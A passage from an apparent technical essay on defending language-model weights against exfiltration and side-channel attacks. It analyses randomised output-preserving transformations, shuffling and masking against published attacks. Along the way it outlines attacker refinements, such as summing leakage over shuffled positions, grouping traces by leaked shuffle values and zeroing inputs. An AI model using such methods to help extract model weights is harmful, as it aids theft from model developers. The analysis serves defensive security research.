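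The paper's version would also leave much of a model unchanged. In LLaMA-2 7B, the attention rotations do not change the gated layer, which holds about two-thirds of each layer's weights. A defender would need to add the other transformations, such as reordering the neurons and rotating the residual stream. The paper's equations also allow any invertible matrix for the queries and keys, but a model with RoPE permits only rotations and scalings of pairs of dimensions.

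A reader made a similar suggestion in the comments on *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, a blog post about detecting stolen weights in outgoing text. The post considers a data centre with perfect physical security, where the weights can leave only through the internet connection. The commenter proposed creating many equivalent models and switching between them over time, or running different ones on different servers. The commenter thought permutations were easy to generate but "fairly easy for an attacker to compensate for". They preferred continuous symmetries, in which gradual adjustments to some weights offset adjustments to others, because an attacker would find these harder to reason about.

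The commenter thought such symmetries would be hard to generate and asked for help from specialists in singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different weights fit the data equally well. Engineers can already write down some of them, including the rotations and scalings described above. The commenter wanted to search more broadly, for directions in which both the slope and the curvature of the training error are zero. A small step in such a direction barely changes the training error but may change the model's output for some inputs, so it is not necessarily a functional invariant. Continuous symmetries are also not necessarily hard to undo, since Brown and colleagues designed their canonicalisation attack for rotations, which are continuous.

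The defence's usefulness also depends on how fast the weights leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted upload limits to slow this kind of theft. The paper also gives an example of a very fast theft, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at once. Changing the weights every few minutes would not stop this, although running a different version on each server might. The defence should do more against a leak of 1% of the weights per month, but the paper suggests that very slow leaks may matter little economically to either side. The defence is therefore probably most useful against leaks that last days or weeks.

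### From network leaks to physical measurements

Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude hardware security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report from the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 security experts, likewise lists side-channel attacks and weight exfiltration as separate techniques. IAPS judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. There seems to be no published proposal to defend against side-channel attacks by repeatedly applying functional invariants to a model's weights, and no experiment that measures how well this would work.

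The closest work, *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (2025), proposes changing how a model is trained, rather than changing its finished weights, to make side-channel attacks harder on existing Edge TPUs. These are small accelerators for devices outside data centres. According to the paper, the protection may be weaker than that of earlier defences.

*Compilation as defense*, by the security company Mindgard, reports on changes to the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Mindgard found that after 500 rounds of optimisation, an attack called DeepSniffer was up to 43% less successful at reconstructing a model's architecture. The company suggests that the method might serve as a moving-target defence, but the experiment concerned the arrangement of the layers, not the values of the weights.

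Other plans for data centres try to stop information from getting out. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) relies on strict partitioning, links that carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* treats each side channel as a communication line with a maximum capacity:

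C = B · log₂(1 + SNR)

Here B is the range of frequencies available and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, wants defenders to reduce C for every physically possible channel by weakening the signal, adding noise or narrowing the range of frequencies. Re-randomising the weights does none of these. The chip emits as much as before, and the defender hopes the information in the emissions goes out of date before the attacker has enough of it.

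In one respect, the defence should work better against a side-channel attacker than against a network thief. The network thief reads exact weights, so every stolen piece is correct for the version it came from. The side-channel attacker gets only faint evidence about a weight from each measurement, and needs many measurements to work out its value. If the weights change before the attacker has taken enough measurements, the attacker may not recover even one weight, and will have no complete matrices to canonicalise. But if the changes come too late to prevent this, the attacker obtains exact pieces of several versions, like the network thief.

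### The case for the defence

The best case for using this defence against side channels rests on four premises:

1. An attacker has to combine many measurements of a weight to recover it.
2. The operator changes the weights before the attacker has enough measurements.
3. The attacker does not know which transformation the operator used and cannot work it out.
4. Without knowing the transformations, the attacker cannot combine measurements of different versions.

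If all four are true, the attacker can go on measuring for years without recovering the model.

The attacks in the extraction experiments took between about a thousand and 20 million traces, which supports the claim that attackers need many measurements. The claim is false for an attacker who reads the weights directly from memory, and uncertain for long prompts, because a single trace can contain hundreds of uses of the same weight. Whether the operator can change the weights in time depends on speed and cost, and keeping the transformation secret depends on the random numbers and the hardware that applies them.

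The hardest claim to establish is that an attacker cannot combine measurements of different versions. A transformation may leave some property of the weights unchanged, and an attacker could then keep gathering evidence about that property across every version. Reordering, for example, moves each weight but does not change its value.

How much of this argument applies depends on how often the operator changes the weights. If the operator applies one secret transformation before deployment and never changes it, the attacker keeps measuring the same transformed weights and eventually recovers a working equivalent model, without needing to know the transformation. A fixed transformation can still help in the narrower case where an attacker combines measurements from several machines, each running a differently transformed version of the model.

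Changing the weights periodically limits how many measurements of each version the attacker can collect. The table shows how many times a chip uses each weight before the weight changes, for a service that processes 1,000 tokens a second.

| When the operator changes the weights | Uses of each weight in one version |
|---|---|
| Never | No limit |
| Every hour | 3,600,000 |
| Every 60 seconds | 60,000 |
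| After every request (2,000-token prompt, 500-token answer) | About 2,500 |
| After every token | 1 |

Even a new transformation for every request exposes each version of the weights thousands of times. The standard for masking is stricter. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an earlier version of Batina and colleagues' study, states that a new, independent random mask for every neuron in every run would prevent the attacks it describes, but might slow the model substantially.

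### How short the interval has to be

The figures in the table assume a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights. If the model processes r tokens a second and the operator changes the weights every Δ seconds, the chip uses each weight rΔ times per version. If an attack needs N uses of a weight to recover it, the operator has to keep rΔ below N, so:

Δ < N / r

At 1,000 tokens a second, a 60-second interval is short enough only if the attack needs more than 60,000 uses.

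N varies widely between published attacks. The best attack in *Kraken* involved about 480,000 uses of the weight across all its traces. At 1,000 tokens a second, the chip would reach that number in eight minutes. The attack on an 8-bit microcontroller needed about 1,000 traces, which would take the chip one second if each trace contained a single use. The longest attack on the Jetson Nano used up to 20 million traces, which would take more than five and a half hours even at one use per trace.

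None of these figures came from a data-centre GPU running a large language model, so an operator cannot use them to determine what interval is safe. The much greater noise on a large chip should raise N, while better probes and statistical methods will lower it. An operator would have to choose an interval well below the lowest plausible estimate.

Several features of real services change the calculation:

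- The rate r includes tokens in the prompt, which a GPU can process in parallel and therefore much faster than it generates an answer. A server reading long prompts at 20,000 tokens a second would use each weight 1.2 million times in a minute.
- If an attacker measures ten machines that run the same version, they collect evidence ten times as fast. The operator can prevent this by giving each machine its own version, as the LessWrong commenter suggested for network theft.
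- Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks of weights. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert's weights are in use 1,875 times in the 60-second example instead of 60,000. The attention weights still process every token, and popular experts process more than the average.

An attacker can reuse one set of traces to recover many weights, as Batina and colleagues did, so if the interval between changes is slightly too long for one weight, it is probably too long for many others. Even when the interval is short enough to prevent full recovery, the traces still leak partial information. In *Kraken*'s far-field test, the correct value ranked near the top even where it did not come first, which narrows the search considerably.

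### What each change costs

The amount of arithmetic needed to change the weights depends mostly on the type of transformation. Multiplying a d × d weight matrix by an unrestricted rotation takes d³ multiplications. Passing one token through the matrix takes d², so the rotation requires about as much arithmetic as processing d tokens. The same ratio holds for rotating the residual stream of a whole model, because every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream has one dimension of size d.

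For LLaMA-2 7B, d is 4,096. At 1,000 tokens a second, a new unrestricted rotation every 60 seconds would add about 7% to the arithmetic. A new rotation for every 2,500-token request would add about 160%, and a new one for every token would multiply it by about 4,000.

Simpler transformations need much less arithmetic. A Hadamard rotation, for example, uses a regular pattern of plus and minus signs, so a chip can replace the full multiplication with log₂ d rounds of additions and subtractions. The operator can randomise it by first flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates. The table compares the arithmetic for matrices of width 4,096.

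| Transformation | Arithmetic, in tokens passed through the same matrix |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted rotation of the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Unrestricted change to the values within a 128-number head | 128 |
| Rotation in blocks of 64 | 64 |
| Hadamard rotation | About 12 |
| Rotation of query–key pairs | About 2 |
| Scaling | About 1 |
| Reordering | None, only movement of data |

A Hadamard rotation takes as much arithmetic as processing 12 tokens, so doing one for every 2,500-token request would add only about 0.5% to the arithmetic. However, there are far fewer such rotations to choose from, and an attacker who knows the method already knows the pattern and has to find only the signs.

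Even reordering adds memory traffic, because the chip has to read every weight from memory and write it back in a new place. Generating one token for each user in a batch requires reading all the weights once, so a full reordering moves about twice as much data as one generation step. This is negligible once a minute, but reordering before every step would roughly triple the memory traffic. For a quantised model, each new rotation also requires quantising the weights again.

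The operator could prepare the next version on another machine and then load it, as in Brown and colleagues' scheme. Their 1.8-trillion-weight model occupies 3.6 terabytes, so loading a new version every minute would mean moving 60 gigabytes a second. The operator would have to pause the service during each swap or have enough memory for two copies of the weights. A new rotation of the residual stream has to take effect in every layer at once, even when the layers are spread over many chips, but the operator can reorder or rescale neurons one layer at a time.

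### Conversations in progress

A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key–value cache so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new token. This cache can cause errors if the operator changes the attention weights in the middle of an answer. In the earlier attention example, the score stayed at 5 because the query and the key changed together. If the chip instead compares the new query (3, 2) with the old key (3, 1) from the cache, the score becomes 3·3 + 2·1 = 11, and the model gives that token the wrong amount of attention.

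The operator can let current conversations finish on the old weights, but needs memory for both versions until they do. It can also discard the cache and reprocess the conversations from the beginning. Transforming the cached keys and values to match the new weights usually takes less computation. For LLaMA-2 7B, it takes about 0.25% of the arithmetic needed to recalculate them. The cache can be large, though. At 16-bit precision it takes up about half a megabyte per token, so 100,000 cached tokens occupy about 52 gigabytes, almost four times as much as the weights. Repeated conversions would also add rounding errors to long conversations.

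Most of the transformations avoid this problem because they leave the keys and values unchanged. These include rotating the residual stream, reordering the neurons in a gated layer and rescaling the up-projection. An operator could therefore make these changes between any two tokens, and change the queries, keys, values or order of the heads only during a pause. The query–key and value–output transformations would then stay in place for longer, and the interval condition would have to allow for this.

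Changing the weights could also interfere with another defence against theft. Rinberg and colleagues check a model's answers for hidden data by regenerating them with the same random seed. They found that more than about 98% of tokens match exactly, so an unusual number of mismatches can suggest tampering. In a test by Fernandez and colleagues, a combination of three output-preserving transformations changed 1.77% of predicted tokens through rounding alone. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest that regenerating an answer with a different version of the weights could roughly double the usual number of mismatches. The verifier could avoid this by using the same version, but the operator would then have to store old versions, or the random numbers that produced them, and keep them secret.

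### Keeping the transformation secret

Anyone who can predict the random numbers can undo the transformations. The operator therefore needs an unpredictable starting value, or seed, and a cryptographic generator to expand it into as many random numbers as the transformation requires. Each gated layer in LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 hidden neurons, and putting them in a random order takes about 132,000 random bits. All 32 layers need only about half a megabyte. An unrestricted rotation of width 4,096 takes more, because the usual method starts with a table of almost 17 million random numbers.

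According to *Defending Side Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel Level Parallelization*, masking needs a lot of randomness throughout the computation, which uses up chip resources and complicates control. An operator who instead changes the weights once a minute can generate the random numbers in advance. This advantage over masking shrinks as the interval between changes gets shorter.

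Generating and applying the transformation can also leak information. The Fisher–Yates shuffle, the usual method for putting a list in random order, uses a division whose emissions can help an attacker work out the order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) describes a version of the shuffle meant to resist side-channel attacks. A single leaked permutation is less useful to an attacker if the operator replaces it a minute later, but an attacker who could read each new permutation from its own trace could put every version of the weights back in the same order.

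Reusing the original weights creates a less obvious risk. To prevent rounding errors from building up, the operator may start every transformation from the same original copy, so the chip loads the same secret numbers each time, perhaps in the same order. With a 60-second interval, an attacker could record this 1,440 times a day. The correlation attack described earlier would not work directly, because the attacker does not know the random numbers that multiply the weights. But loading a weight can reveal how many of its bits are 1s, and averaging many recordings would make that count clearer. The count would give away only part of each weight, since an 8-bit weight with four 1s could have any of 70 values. A GPU also loads many weights at once, which would make it harder to isolate the signal from any one of them. Nobody seems to have measured how much an attacker could learn this way.

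The operator can avoid repeatedly loading the original weights by transforming the current version instead. This works well for reordering and for scaling by powers of two, but repeated rotations would gradually degrade the model. For rotations, the operator could prepare each version on a separate machine and send only the result to the GPU. This keeps the original weights away from a probe at the GPU, but the separate machine then needs protection from the same kind of measurement.

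## Randomising the order of the operations

Reordering neurons is one of the simplest output-preserving transformations, and on some hardware it amounts to shuffling the operations. A microcontroller computes a layer's neurons one at a time, in the order their weights are stored in memory. If the operator reorders the neurons before every run, each neuron's calculation happens at an unpredictable time. Experiments on shuffling are therefore the closest available evidence on how well reordering would work.

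Shuffling leaves the weights where they are and has the processor look up which one to use next, so it can randomise the order of the neurons and, separately, the order of the multiplications inside each neuron. Reordering moves the weights themselves, which changes when each neuron runs. The next layer's columns move to match, so the order in which every neuron in that layer adds up its products also changes.

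A permutation that the operator chooses once gives no protection against a correlation attack. The first neuron the chip processes may have been the fortieth in the original model, but it comes first in every trace, so the attacker recovers the layer in its new order.

### Reordering on a parallel chip

A GPU computes many neurons at once. It divides a layer's neurons into groups called tiles. One processing block handles the neurons in a tile together, each in its own lane of arithmetic units. Reordering can move a neuron to another lane, tile or block, but this doesn't necessarily change when the chip processes it.

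The gate in LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 neurons, which would make 86 tiles of 128. A chip with a single processing block would run the tiles in turn, so a neuron could fall into any of 86 time slots. A chip with 86 or more blocks could run them all at once. A power observer, who records the sum of everything on the chip, would then get the same total whatever the order, if all the lanes leak alike. A probe observer, whose recording comes mostly from one block, would find a given neuron in that block in only about one run in 86.

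The down-projection gains more from the same reordering. Each of its neurons adds up 11,008 products over time, and the reordering changes that sequence in every lane. Horvath and colleagues found that an RTX 4090 combined eight products in each result it wrote to a register. If the chip did the same here, a weight could be used at any of 1,376 moments, and its product would usually be grouped with different products each time. The attacker would have to predict the whole group and the running total before it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on a GPU.

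### How many more traces an attacker needs

Suppose a chip performs N independent operations one after another, and the attacker wants the weight used in one of them. Without shuffling, the measurement at the right moment is:

t = a·h + e

Here h is the leakage predicted from the correct weight, a converts it into units of power, and e is noise. When noise dominates, the correlation ρ between h and t is small, and the number of traces needed grows as 1/ρ², so halving ρ requires four times as many traces.

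With shuffling, the target operation happens at a given moment in only one of every N runs on average. In the other runs, the measurement at that moment is unrelated to h. The part of the measurement that varies with h therefore shrinks to 1/N on average, while the spread of the measurements stays about the same. This reduces the correlation from ρ to ρ/N, so the attacker needs about N² times as many traces.

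The attacker can do better by summing the measurements from all N moments in each trace. The sum always contains the target's contribution, a·h, plus the noise from all N moments. Independent noise partly cancels, so its spread grows only by a factor of √N. The correlation falls to ρ/√N, so the attacker needs about N times as many traces. The table shows both cases for 64 operations and an attack that needs 1,000 traces without shuffling.

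| What the attacker measures | Correlation | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| The right moment, with a fixed order | ρ | 1,000 |
| One moment, with shuffling | ρ/64 | 64² × 1,000 = 4,096,000 |
| The sum of all 64 moments, with shuffling | ρ/8 | 64 × 1,000 = 64,000 |

Both figures for shuffling assume a new order for every trace. In the earlier example of a 60-second interval, the chip uses each order 60,000 times. An attacker who needs 1,000 traces would collect them long before the order changed, so the reordering would provide no protection.

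Summing also requires each product to leak separately. If the chip leaks only a running total, that total depends on which operations came earlier, so the attacker cannot predict it from one weight. Shuffling whole neurons also makes the attack harder, because all the neurons in a layer multiply the same inputs and so their leakage is correlated. The attacker may still detect the weights that multiply a given input, but has to separate them and work out which neuron each belongs to.

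### Tests on small processors

*Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (Brosch, Probst and Sigl, 2022) applied shuffling to a neural network on a microcontroller and concluded that an attack on a commonly used network was no longer feasible in a reasonable time. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, the 2022 paper estimated that attacking even a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would require about 47 million traces. The N² rule would give that figure for the 150 multiplications between the first two layers if the unshuffled attack took about 2,100 traces. On the same assumptions, summing all 150 positions would reduce the number of traces to about 315,000.

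Three later studies tested different ways of choosing the order. In *BLACKJACK*, Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) designed a small circuit that chooses it inside the processor. *Make Shuffling Great Again* keeps the shuffle in software but changes the algorithm. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong and Xu (2025) modified an open-source processor to run the steps of a loop in a varying order.

| Study | Device and network | Traces needed without shuffling | Traces tried with shuffling | What the attacker recovered | Extra running time |
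|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesan and colleagues | ARM Cortex-M0+; layers of 32, 10 and 5 | 100 | 200, and 1,000 in a further check | No usable weights | 0.56% on average, in simulation |
| *Make Shuffling Great Again* | ARM Cortex-M4; layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 | A few hundred | 50,000 | The sign of the weight | 4–10% |
| Narkthong and Xu | Modified Ibex processor at 50 MHz; one neuron with 16 weights | 22 to 1,100 | 1 million | The first weight | Negligible, according to the designers |

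All three tests used the standard correlation attack, and none of the papers describes summing the leakage over all positions. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how well shuffling works against an attacker who adapts to it.

Ganesan and colleagues used the weights they recovered from shuffled traces to rebuild a classifier of handwritten digits. It scored 11.7%, compared with 92.9% for the original and 10% for random guessing. But the attack used only 200 traces, which makes it a weak test of shuffling. In their demonstration with 16 weights, the attack needed 30 traces without shuffling. By the arithmetic above, it would need about 480 with shuffling if the attacker used summing, and about 7,700 otherwise.

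They nevertheless estimate that recovering the 64 weights of one shuffled neuron would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces a second. This allows one trace for each of the 64! possible orders, but an attacker looking for one weight only has to allow for its 64 possible positions. If the attack needed 100 traces before shuffling, it would now need about 410,000 without summing (seven minutes of measurement) or 6,400 with summing (about six seconds). The device was probably too quiet for the rule to be accurate, but even if the larger figure were a thousand times too low, the attack would take five days.

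The circuit also doesn't fully shuffle a neuron's multiplications. It divides them into 16 bins, picks a bin at random each time, and runs the next multiplication from that bin. The first multiplication is therefore one of only 16, however many weights the neuron has. Each of those 16 weights comes first in one run out of 16, so an attacker who measures only that moment needs about 16² = 256 times as many traces, which raises a baseline of 100 to 25,600.

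The result in *Make Shuffling Great Again* is harder to dismiss. The attacker searched for a single weight, 1.43, among 401 candidates while holding the other six inputs at 0.5. With seven positions and a baseline of 300 traces, the attack should have succeeded after about 15,000 traces under the N² rule, but it still failed after 50,000. This is probably because the unshuffled measurements had very little noise, with correlations near 1. The rule assumes that noise dominates, whereas on a low-noise device the shuffling adds most of the uncertainty.

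Summing the leakage over all seven positions might work much better in that experiment. The other six inputs never changed, so if each product leaks separately, their products would add the same total in every run, whatever the order. The sum would therefore remove the variation introduced by shuffling. The paper suggests testing other ways of processing the traces.

Narkthong and Xu's processor starts the loop at a random point and then shuffles the steps within small blocks, so each weight is almost equally likely to appear at any moment. With blocks of four, the first weight took about 50,000 traces to recover instead of 213. That is about 235 times as many, close to the factor of 16² = 256 that the rule predicts. With blocks of eight, it took only 5,238 traces, so individual results vary widely.

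They also tried a stronger attacker who already knew all the weights before the target. This attacker recovered 10 of the 16 weights with blocks of four and 4 of the 16 with blocks of eight. The attacker had more information than a real one would have, but the attack was not designed for shuffling and still predicted the running total as if the chip had added the products in their original order.

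This stronger attacker recovered the last weight easily, using about 1,100 traces with blocks of four and 2,200 with blocks of eight. The order of the additions doesn't affect the final total, so it leaks in the same way in every run. A real attacker who controls the inputs could exploit this by setting every input except one to zero. The final total then depends on only one weight, and shuffling the multiplications inside the neuron makes no difference. *Make Shuffling Great Again* reports that Brosch and colleagues added a protection against zeroed inputs for this reason. An attacker usually cannot zero a language model's inputs in this way.

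### How the order itself can leak

The division in the Fisher–Yates shuffle can reveal the order the shuffle generates. The shuffle starts with a numbered list and fills the places from last to first. For place i, it draws a random number r, divides r by i + 1 to get the remainder j, and swaps the items in places i and j.

The Cortex-M0+ has no circuit for division, so it divides by repeated shifts and subtractions, whose duration and power use depend on the numbers involved. Ganesan and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings of these divisions. The attacker already knows the divisor, which falls by one at each step of the shuffle, so the classifier only has to identify r. It did so with 100% accuracy from a single trace. The attacker can then calculate every swap, undo the shuffle and carry out the ordinary attack, so the software shuffle provides no protection.

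The algorithm in *Make Shuffling Great Again* hides r from the division. For each divisor n = i + 1, the device stores two secret numbers, s₁ and s₂, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. It draws a second random number r′ and calculates:

t = (r·s₁ + r′·n) mod n

j = t·s₂ mod n

Multiplying by s₂ cancels the effect of s₁, so j is the same as in the original shuffle. For example, with n = 7, r = 12, r′ = 4, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 5, the device divides 12·3 + 4·7 = 64 by 7 and gets the remainder t = 1. It then calculates j = 1·5 = 5, which is also the remainder of 12 divided by 7. This last step uses Blakely's method, which needs only additions, comparisons and subtractions. An attacker who reads the division learns 64 and 1, but not 5.

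For a layer with 20 inputs, the paper estimates that an attacker would have to try about 2⁴⁵ combinations of the secret numbers, assuming that the attacker has to guess them all together. But the first swap alone determines which multiplication comes last, and because the secret numbers stay the same from run to run, each value of t always gives the same j in that swap. An attacker who can read t, as the paper allows, could group the traces by t, so that the last multiplication uses the same weight throughout each group. A correlation attack on each group might then recover the weights one at a time. Nobody seems to have tested this attack, and using new secret numbers for every run should prevent it, with some extra overhead.

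How much software shuffling slows a network depends mainly on how often the program draws a new order. Ganesan and colleagues drew one for every neuron, and their networks took twice as long to run on average. *Make Shuffling Great Again* draws one order per layer and uses it for every neuron in that layer. Reordering the previous layer's neurons has the same effect, because every neuron in the layer then receives its inputs in the same new order.

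Unlike shuffling, reordering the stored weights lets the chip read its memory in the usual sequence during inference, so it doesn't need to look up a list of positions, which could leak like any other data. The chip handles the new order only while generating it and moving the weights. Moving them causes memory traffic, so an operator would probably have to keep each order for many tokens.

### Delaying or skipping operations

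Other defences change the timing of operations without changing their order. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) adds random delays to activation functions on a Cortex-M4. Shuffling does not stop an attacker from identifying an activation function by its running time, which the delays are meant to hide. The delays increase the running time of a neuron with 4,096 inputs by between 2.8% and 11%.

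The delays passed a statistical test that compared 5,000 timings for one fixed input with 5,000 for random inputs, but they did not remove the timing difference between activation functions. Without the delays, ReLU was on average 0.43 milliseconds faster than sigmoid. With them, it was still 0.41 milliseconds faster, averaged over 2,000 runs of each. An attacker who averages enough runs could therefore still distinguish the two functions.

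MACPruning, a defence by Ding and colleagues, randomly skips some multiplications in a network's first layer. It always processes the inputs that matter most to accuracy and may skip the rest. The timing of the remaining operations and the running total therefore vary from run to run. In theory, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of operations the chip may skip.

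Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke this defence in *Double Strike* by recognising the skips. Important, unimportant and skipped multiplications each have a distinct length and shape in the trace. The attacker labels every operation, discards the unimportant ones and joins the rest, so the same weight appears at the same place in every trace. They also remove the skipped inputs from their predictions, then run the standard correlation attack.

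Casalino and colleagues tested both attacks on the same five sets of 50,000 traces, from their own implementation of MACPruning on a Cortex-M4. They assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights in each neuron. The standard attack recovered 3 of the 25 important weights they targeted, so testing it alone would have made the defence look effective. The adapted attack recovered 24.

They argue that removing the program branches that cause the different shapes would not be enough. As long as skipping an operation looks different from performing it, an attacker can compare many traces and find the operations that the chip never skips. This weakness does not apply directly to shuffling, because shuffled multiplications all run the same instructions and differ only in their data.

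Attackers have found other ways to defeat shuffling in cryptography. Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson (2023), in *A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, attacked key-exchange software protected by both shuffling and masking. After training neural networks to interpret its power traces, they recovered a session key from 257 traces and the secret key from 6,168, with both counts multiplied by the number of times they repeated each measurement. These counts do not transfer to neural networks, because a model has far more secret values than an encryption key. But none of the three tests in the table above used a trained attack of this kind.

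## Whether a random transformation works as a mask

Shuffling hides when a chip processes a weight, but the weight itself still appears somewhere in every trace. Masking hides the value by replacing it with random shares. Randomly rotating or rescaling the weights also replaces their values, and doesn't require new hardware, but none of the output-preserving transformations fully meets the exact definition of masking.

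### What masking requires

Dubey and Aysu's *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware* gives the usual definition, from cryptography. It assumes an attacker who can read any t wires of a circuit perfectly. The circuit is t-probing secure if every combination of t wires is statistically independent of the secrets, meaning the readings have the same probabilities whatever the secrets are. In first-order masking, t is 1, so no single intermediate value carries any information about a weight.

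Additive masking does this with arithmetic that wraps around. Suppose a weight w is an 8-bit number and the chip calculates modulo 256, so that 255 + 1 gives 0. The chip draws a random number r between 0 and 255, then works with the two shares r and w − r. The table shows two runs with a weight of 5 and an input of 13.

| Value, modulo 256 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Random share r | 200 | 17 |
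| Other share, 5 − r | 61 | 244 |
| 13 · r | 40 | 221 |
| 13 · (5 − r) | 25 | 100 |
| Sum of the two products | 65 | 65 |

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight of 13 by an input of 5. A masked chip picks a random number r from 0 to 255 and splits the weight into two shares, r and 13 − r, modulo 256. It multiplies each share by 5 and passes the two products on separately. They always sum to 65 modulo 256, but the chip never adds them. An attacker who reads the second share as 61 learns nothing about the weight, because a weight of 13 gives that share when r is 208 and a weight of 7 gives it when r is 202. Every weight produces each of the 256 possible shares equally often.

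An attacker who reads both shares can add them to recover the weight, since 200 + 61 wraps around to 5. This is a second-order attack, and noise makes it much harder than a first-order one because the attacker has to multiply two noisy measurements. When noise dominates, doubling it quadruples the number of traces needed for a first-order attack but multiplies the number needed for a second-order attack by 16. Using more shares forces the attacker to combine more values, but multiplying two values that each have t + 1 shares then takes (t + 1)² multiplications.

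The wrap-around is essential. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) split each 8-bit input a into r and a − r, but their neural network used ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result. The difference is positive about 75% of the time when a is above 128 and about 25% of the time when a is below 128, so its sign reveals something about a. They protected the sign bit with circuits designed to draw constant power, but a statistical test could still detect the sign's leakage after 40,000 traces.

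GPUs usually run large models in floating-point numbers, which don't wrap around either. Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, say that splitting floating-point numbers into shares loses too much precision, so they converted their networks to fixed-point numbers, which behave like integers.

### What it costs to mask a whole network

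Weighted sums are easy to mask because the chip can calculate them separately for each share. Activation functions are harder to mask. ReLU's output, for example, depends on whether the total is negative, and neither share alone contains that information. A masked design therefore needs special circuits that compute the sign from both shares without combining them.

MaskedNet was the first hardware design to do this for a neural network. It ran a network with 1-bit weights on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. An attack that succeeded after 200 traces with the random numbers switched off still failed after 100,000 traces with them on. A second-order attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces even with the random numbers on. Dubey and colleagues point out that their board had little noise, which helped the attacker.

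A year later, *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masked every operation by breaking it into single-bit steps. Each masked addition took 100 clock cycles, so the chip worked on 101 neurons at once to avoid idle cycles. The network ran only 3.5% slower but needed 5.9 times as much logic, most of it to keep track of the unfinished sums. Recording the 2 million test traces took a week and produced 28 terabytes, even though the network had only three hidden layers of 1,010 neurons.

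Later designs have made masking more flexible. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues built a coprocessor that lets a developer switch masking on or off for each layer (*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*). Athanasiou and colleagues masked networks entirely in software. A chip from MIT also encrypts the model's weights (*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*).

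| Design | Extra cost of masking | Traces without a successful first-order attack or detected weight leakage |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, FPGA | 2.3 times the clock cycles, 2.7 times the logic tables | 100,000 |
| BoMaNet, FPGA | 3.5% more clock cycles, 5.9 times the logic | 2 million |
| Athanasiou and colleagues, software | About 5 times the running time for fully connected networks, 2–3 times for convolutional ones | Not comparable |
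| Dubey and colleagues, coprocessor | About twice the clock cycles | 1 million |
| MIT chip | 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy | More than 2 million |

The area figures are not directly comparable. Maji (2022), one of the MIT chip's designers, notes that the chip's figure includes memory, while the figures for two earlier designs count only logic tables and storage cells. Masking a general-purpose processor can add far more overhead. Ganesan and colleagues cite one such design that took 141 times as long to run.

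All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and none ran on a GPU. Masking also usually requires new circuits or control over individual instructions, so an operator usually can't add it to an existing accelerator. Transforming the weights has the advantage of needing neither. It also changes the weights themselves, whereas several of the masked designs randomise only the data that the weights multiply. Dubey and Aysu acknowledge that randomising only the data leaves the weights open to a template attack, in which an attacker compares the target's emissions with recordings from a similar device.

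### Testing each transformation

A mask is perfect if it can turn any secret value into any other with equal probability. Output-preserving transformations cannot do this because they must keep the model's behaviour the same. The table shows what an attacker could learn from exact readings of one transformed number if the operator drew a new transformation for each reading.

| Transformation | What the readings still depend on |
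|---|---|
| Additive mask with wrap-around | Nothing secret |
| Reordering | The collection of weights that can appear in that place |
| Positive scaling | Whether the weight is zero, its sign and its approximate size |
| Scaling by positive or negative factors | Whether the weight is zero and its approximate size |
| Uniformly random rotation | The length of the original vector |

Randomly reordering neurons does not work as a mask because it leaves the values of their weights unchanged. Suppose four neurons apply the weights 1, 3, 3 and 7 to the same input. After a random reordering, the first neuron has the weight 3 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 7 a quarter of the time. A layer with the weights 2, 2, 4 and 6 has the same average, but a probe would never read a 7 from it. In a layer with 11,008 neurons, the weights applied to one input probably follow something close to a smooth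 bell curve, and its width alone would be of little use to an attacker. But reordering moves all of a neuron's weights together, so an attacker who combines several readings from the same neuron can learn which values belong in the same row of the weight matrix.

Scaling does not hide zeros, a weakness cryptographers know from multiplicative masking, which multiplies a secret by a random nonzero number. In arithmetic modulo 7, multiplying 3 by the numbers from 1 to 6 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4, so every nonzero result is equally likely. Any other nonzero secret gives the same six results. But zero stays zero whatever the factor, so an attacker can recognise it. Zeros are common in neural networks, because ReLU produces them and some compression methods set small weights to zero.

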